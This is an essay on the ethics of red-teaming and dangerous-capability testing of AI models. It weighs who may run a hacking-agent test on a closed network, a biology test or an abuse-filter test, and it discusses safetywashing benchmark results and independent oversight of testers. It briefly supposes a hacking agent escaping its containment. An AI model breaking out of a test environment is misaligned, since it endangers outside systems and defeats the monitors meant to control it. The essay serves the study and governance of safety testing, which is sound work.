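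The image test is not permissible as described. The fault is serious and a developer could act on it, but the tester has not shown that checking the training data, testing the filter separately and using detection methods would be inadequate. In most places, nobody has the authority to approve the test either. A policy of letting a child-protection body create a very few images as a last resort might be defensible in public, but it is much harder to imagine defending it to a child whose face had appeared in one. Most developers also would not want their rivals to make such images privately and vouch for the results themselves. If Britain's testing defence comes into use, an independent body subject to strict limits, inspections and real penalties might be justified in running the test when all other methods have failed, though the test could still wrong a real child.

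The researcher in the agent test may attack the practice network if she has verified that it is closed. Measuring the agent's hacking skill can lead to better safeguards, and most of that work can be done on practice machines, which the owner's permission covers. Because some risk to outsiders remains, someone independent should approve the containment, and a monitor should be able to end the run. She could defend that arrangement to the owner of a small firm, and would presumably accept it from a rival. If she only assumed that the network was closed, she had no permission to start. In either case, she must stop as soon as the agent gets out, even if continuing would be informative.

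### When the test improves the product

Suppose the researcher discovers that her agent hacks much better when it can keep notes on its earlier steps. She has to allow this in her safety test, because an attacker would. The product team then adds note-taking to the next release to help customers write software. The test has helped the company build a stronger model, and a critic might wonder whether that was its real purpose.

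This overlap is hard to avoid. METR's evaluation guidelines (2024) recommended training a model further in following instructions and using tools, then giving it the best tools available. Companies do much the same to make their products more useful. OpenAI describes a British hacking exercise in which a budget ten times larger improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

A related complaint is that companies pass off ordinary progress as safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. They tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything else:

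1. They put the scores of 26 chat models on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading, into a table B, and rescaled each column so that the benchmarks were comparable.
2. They calculated PC₁, the set of weights that captures the most variation between the models. Model i's capability score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, the weighted sum of its results.
3. They compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other.

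They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting three kinds of attack on the model's safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

A company that advertises a better score on a misconceptions benchmark as a safety achievement may simply have built a more capable model. Around half of the benchmarks had this problem. The results for attacks and weapons support red-teaming and capability elicitation much more strongly, because a company can't improve those scores just by building a bigger model. More capable models tended to be somewhat easier to attack, and they knew much more that was dangerous.

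One can object that a property may matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients. Ren, Basart and colleagues could agree, since they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by default. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed. Their study is about what a score means, so it can't settle whether the researcher's company may reuse her note-taking method.

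Laboratories have a good answer to part of the criticism. OpenAI treats avoidable weak elicitation as a "measurement failure", because a company that tests a weak version of its model learns little about the danger. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, adds that promises to take precautions once a model becomes dangerously capable depend on accurate tests. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that testing with American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. This is the company's own account, but such improvements would justify the tests.

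This answer justifies measuring the agent with its notes, but not handing the method to the product team. The commercial gain shouldn't count as a benefit when the company decides whether the risk is proportionate, and any added danger from a stronger product should count as part of the risk. Who chose what to elicit also matters. If the researcher already had enough evidence to restrict the model but spent three more weeks improving its hacking because the product team was interested, she spent those weeks on product development.

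A complete ban on sharing methods would go too far, because customers might discover note-taking for themselves, and a company that knows about it can prepare. The test is legitimate if the company could justify running it in the same form even if it brought no commercial gain. Someone outside the product team should then decide whether to pass the method on, and the company shouldn't describe the stronger product as safety research.

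### A researcher without a post

A retired microbiologist wants to run the biology test on a model that anyone can download. She meets every condition, although nobody employs her. She is as skilled as the company's biologist, starts with harmless stand-ins and has a secure archive. A government institute has approved her plan, can inspect her records and will act on what she finds.

She may run the test, since it would be strange to forbid her while allowing an equally careful employee to run it for a company with a product to sell. In more ordinary cases, testers already get permission without being employed to test. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) describes a safe harbour under which participating organisations exempt good-faith researchers from some of their terms of service and support them if third parties bring claims. This permission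 is enough for the abuse test but not for a test that endangers the public.

Her position would be much weaker if no institute had approved the plan, even if she had done everything she could by herself. She could still run the abuse test, because it wrongs nobody. She should not run the biology test, though it may be hard to see why, since her skill and her archive would be just as good.

### Does the role itself add anything?

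If anyone who meets the conditions may run a test, a professional role seems to matter only as evidence that the person holding it has the right skills and safeguards. Gewirth would probably have accepted this, since he rejected a separate morality for professionals.

The best reply is that nobody can authorise herself or make herself answerable. Suppose a thousand people run the biology test, each careful enough to have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a dangerous record. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. They will mostly find the same fault, so the benefit is hardly greater than if a few of them had run the test. Each could truthfully say that her test alone was worth the risk. Somebody has to choose the few who go ahead, and none of the thousand can do this by examining her own conduct.

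A legitimate permission also makes its holder answerable to other people. Someone who holds an office can lose it, and others can ask whoever appointed her to explain the appointment. The unapproved microbiologist can keep honest notes and be hard on herself, but nobody can demand to see the notes or take the work away from her, and anyone her records endanger can complain only to her.

A sceptic can rightly answer that authorisation and answerability are just two more facts, and that someone who had both without a title would be equally justified, as the approved microbiologist shows. But by approving her plan and keeping the power to inspect her, the institute has given her a minor official role, even if it pays her nothing. A role therefore adds something when it provides authorisation and answerability, which no amount of private care can replace, but it adds no power to wrong the people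 at risk.

Employment alone provides much less. A tester in China told Ren and colleagues that red teams act as "security guards for generative AI". A guard may walk round a shop at night because the owner allows it, but the job gives him no authority over people in the street. A company's testers are in much the same position until somebody with authority beyond the company approves their work. Governments are only starting to create offices that can give this approval. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits by AI evaluators mandatory.

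### Too strict for emergencies?

Suppose a powerful model is already available to download and a researcher has good reason to suspect that criminals are using it to plan an attack. If she waits three months for a committee, the answer may come too late, so conditions that normally protect the public could endanger it.

An institute can avoid most of this problem by approving a group of testers and their limits in advance, and by having someone on call who can approve an urgent test the same afternoon. The British law on undercover crimes allows the overseer to hear about an authorisation afterwards, which is reasonable in an emergency but not as a routine. If nobody is available, a researcher might be justified in running the smallest useful test and reporting it immediately, like Feinberg's hiker who breaks into the cabin during a blizzard, but she would have to accept that others might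 decide she was wrong.

Urgency doesn't excuse a tester from every condition. If nobody can act on the result this week, there is no reason to hurry the test. An emergency doesn't justify risking a stranger's server when a test on a closed network would produce the same result. A developer's Friday deadline is a business problem, and the developer can move the deadline.

### Too easy on paper?

The opposite objection is that companies could satisfy all seven conditions superficially by appointing a friendly reviewer, publishing a reassuring policy and keeping logs that nobody reads. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that current red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulations or have caused public controversy. A company could therefore have excellent paperwork for the harms it chose to look for without having examined any others.

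The risk of a self-serving exemption is serious, especially while the rules are voluntary. In September 2026, NPR reports, the heads of six large technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate". A firm that decides when outside assessment is appropriate can avoid it when the findings might be unwelcome.

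Part of the difficulty is that assessors can depend on money from the firms they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund instead. This would help, but under the plan the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, and its members are the firms that the assessors would criticise. A levy that a public body collected and distributed would be more convincing.

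Outsiders can also look for evidence that the conditions have ever changed what the company does. The company could publish how many proposed tests its reviewer refused, how many it stopped early, and which releases it delayed because of a finding. A good company might have few refusals because its staff propose sensible tests, so no single figure would prove much. But if the reviewer has approved every test for three years and no result has ever delayed a product, the company should have to explain why, preferably to someone with access to the logs.
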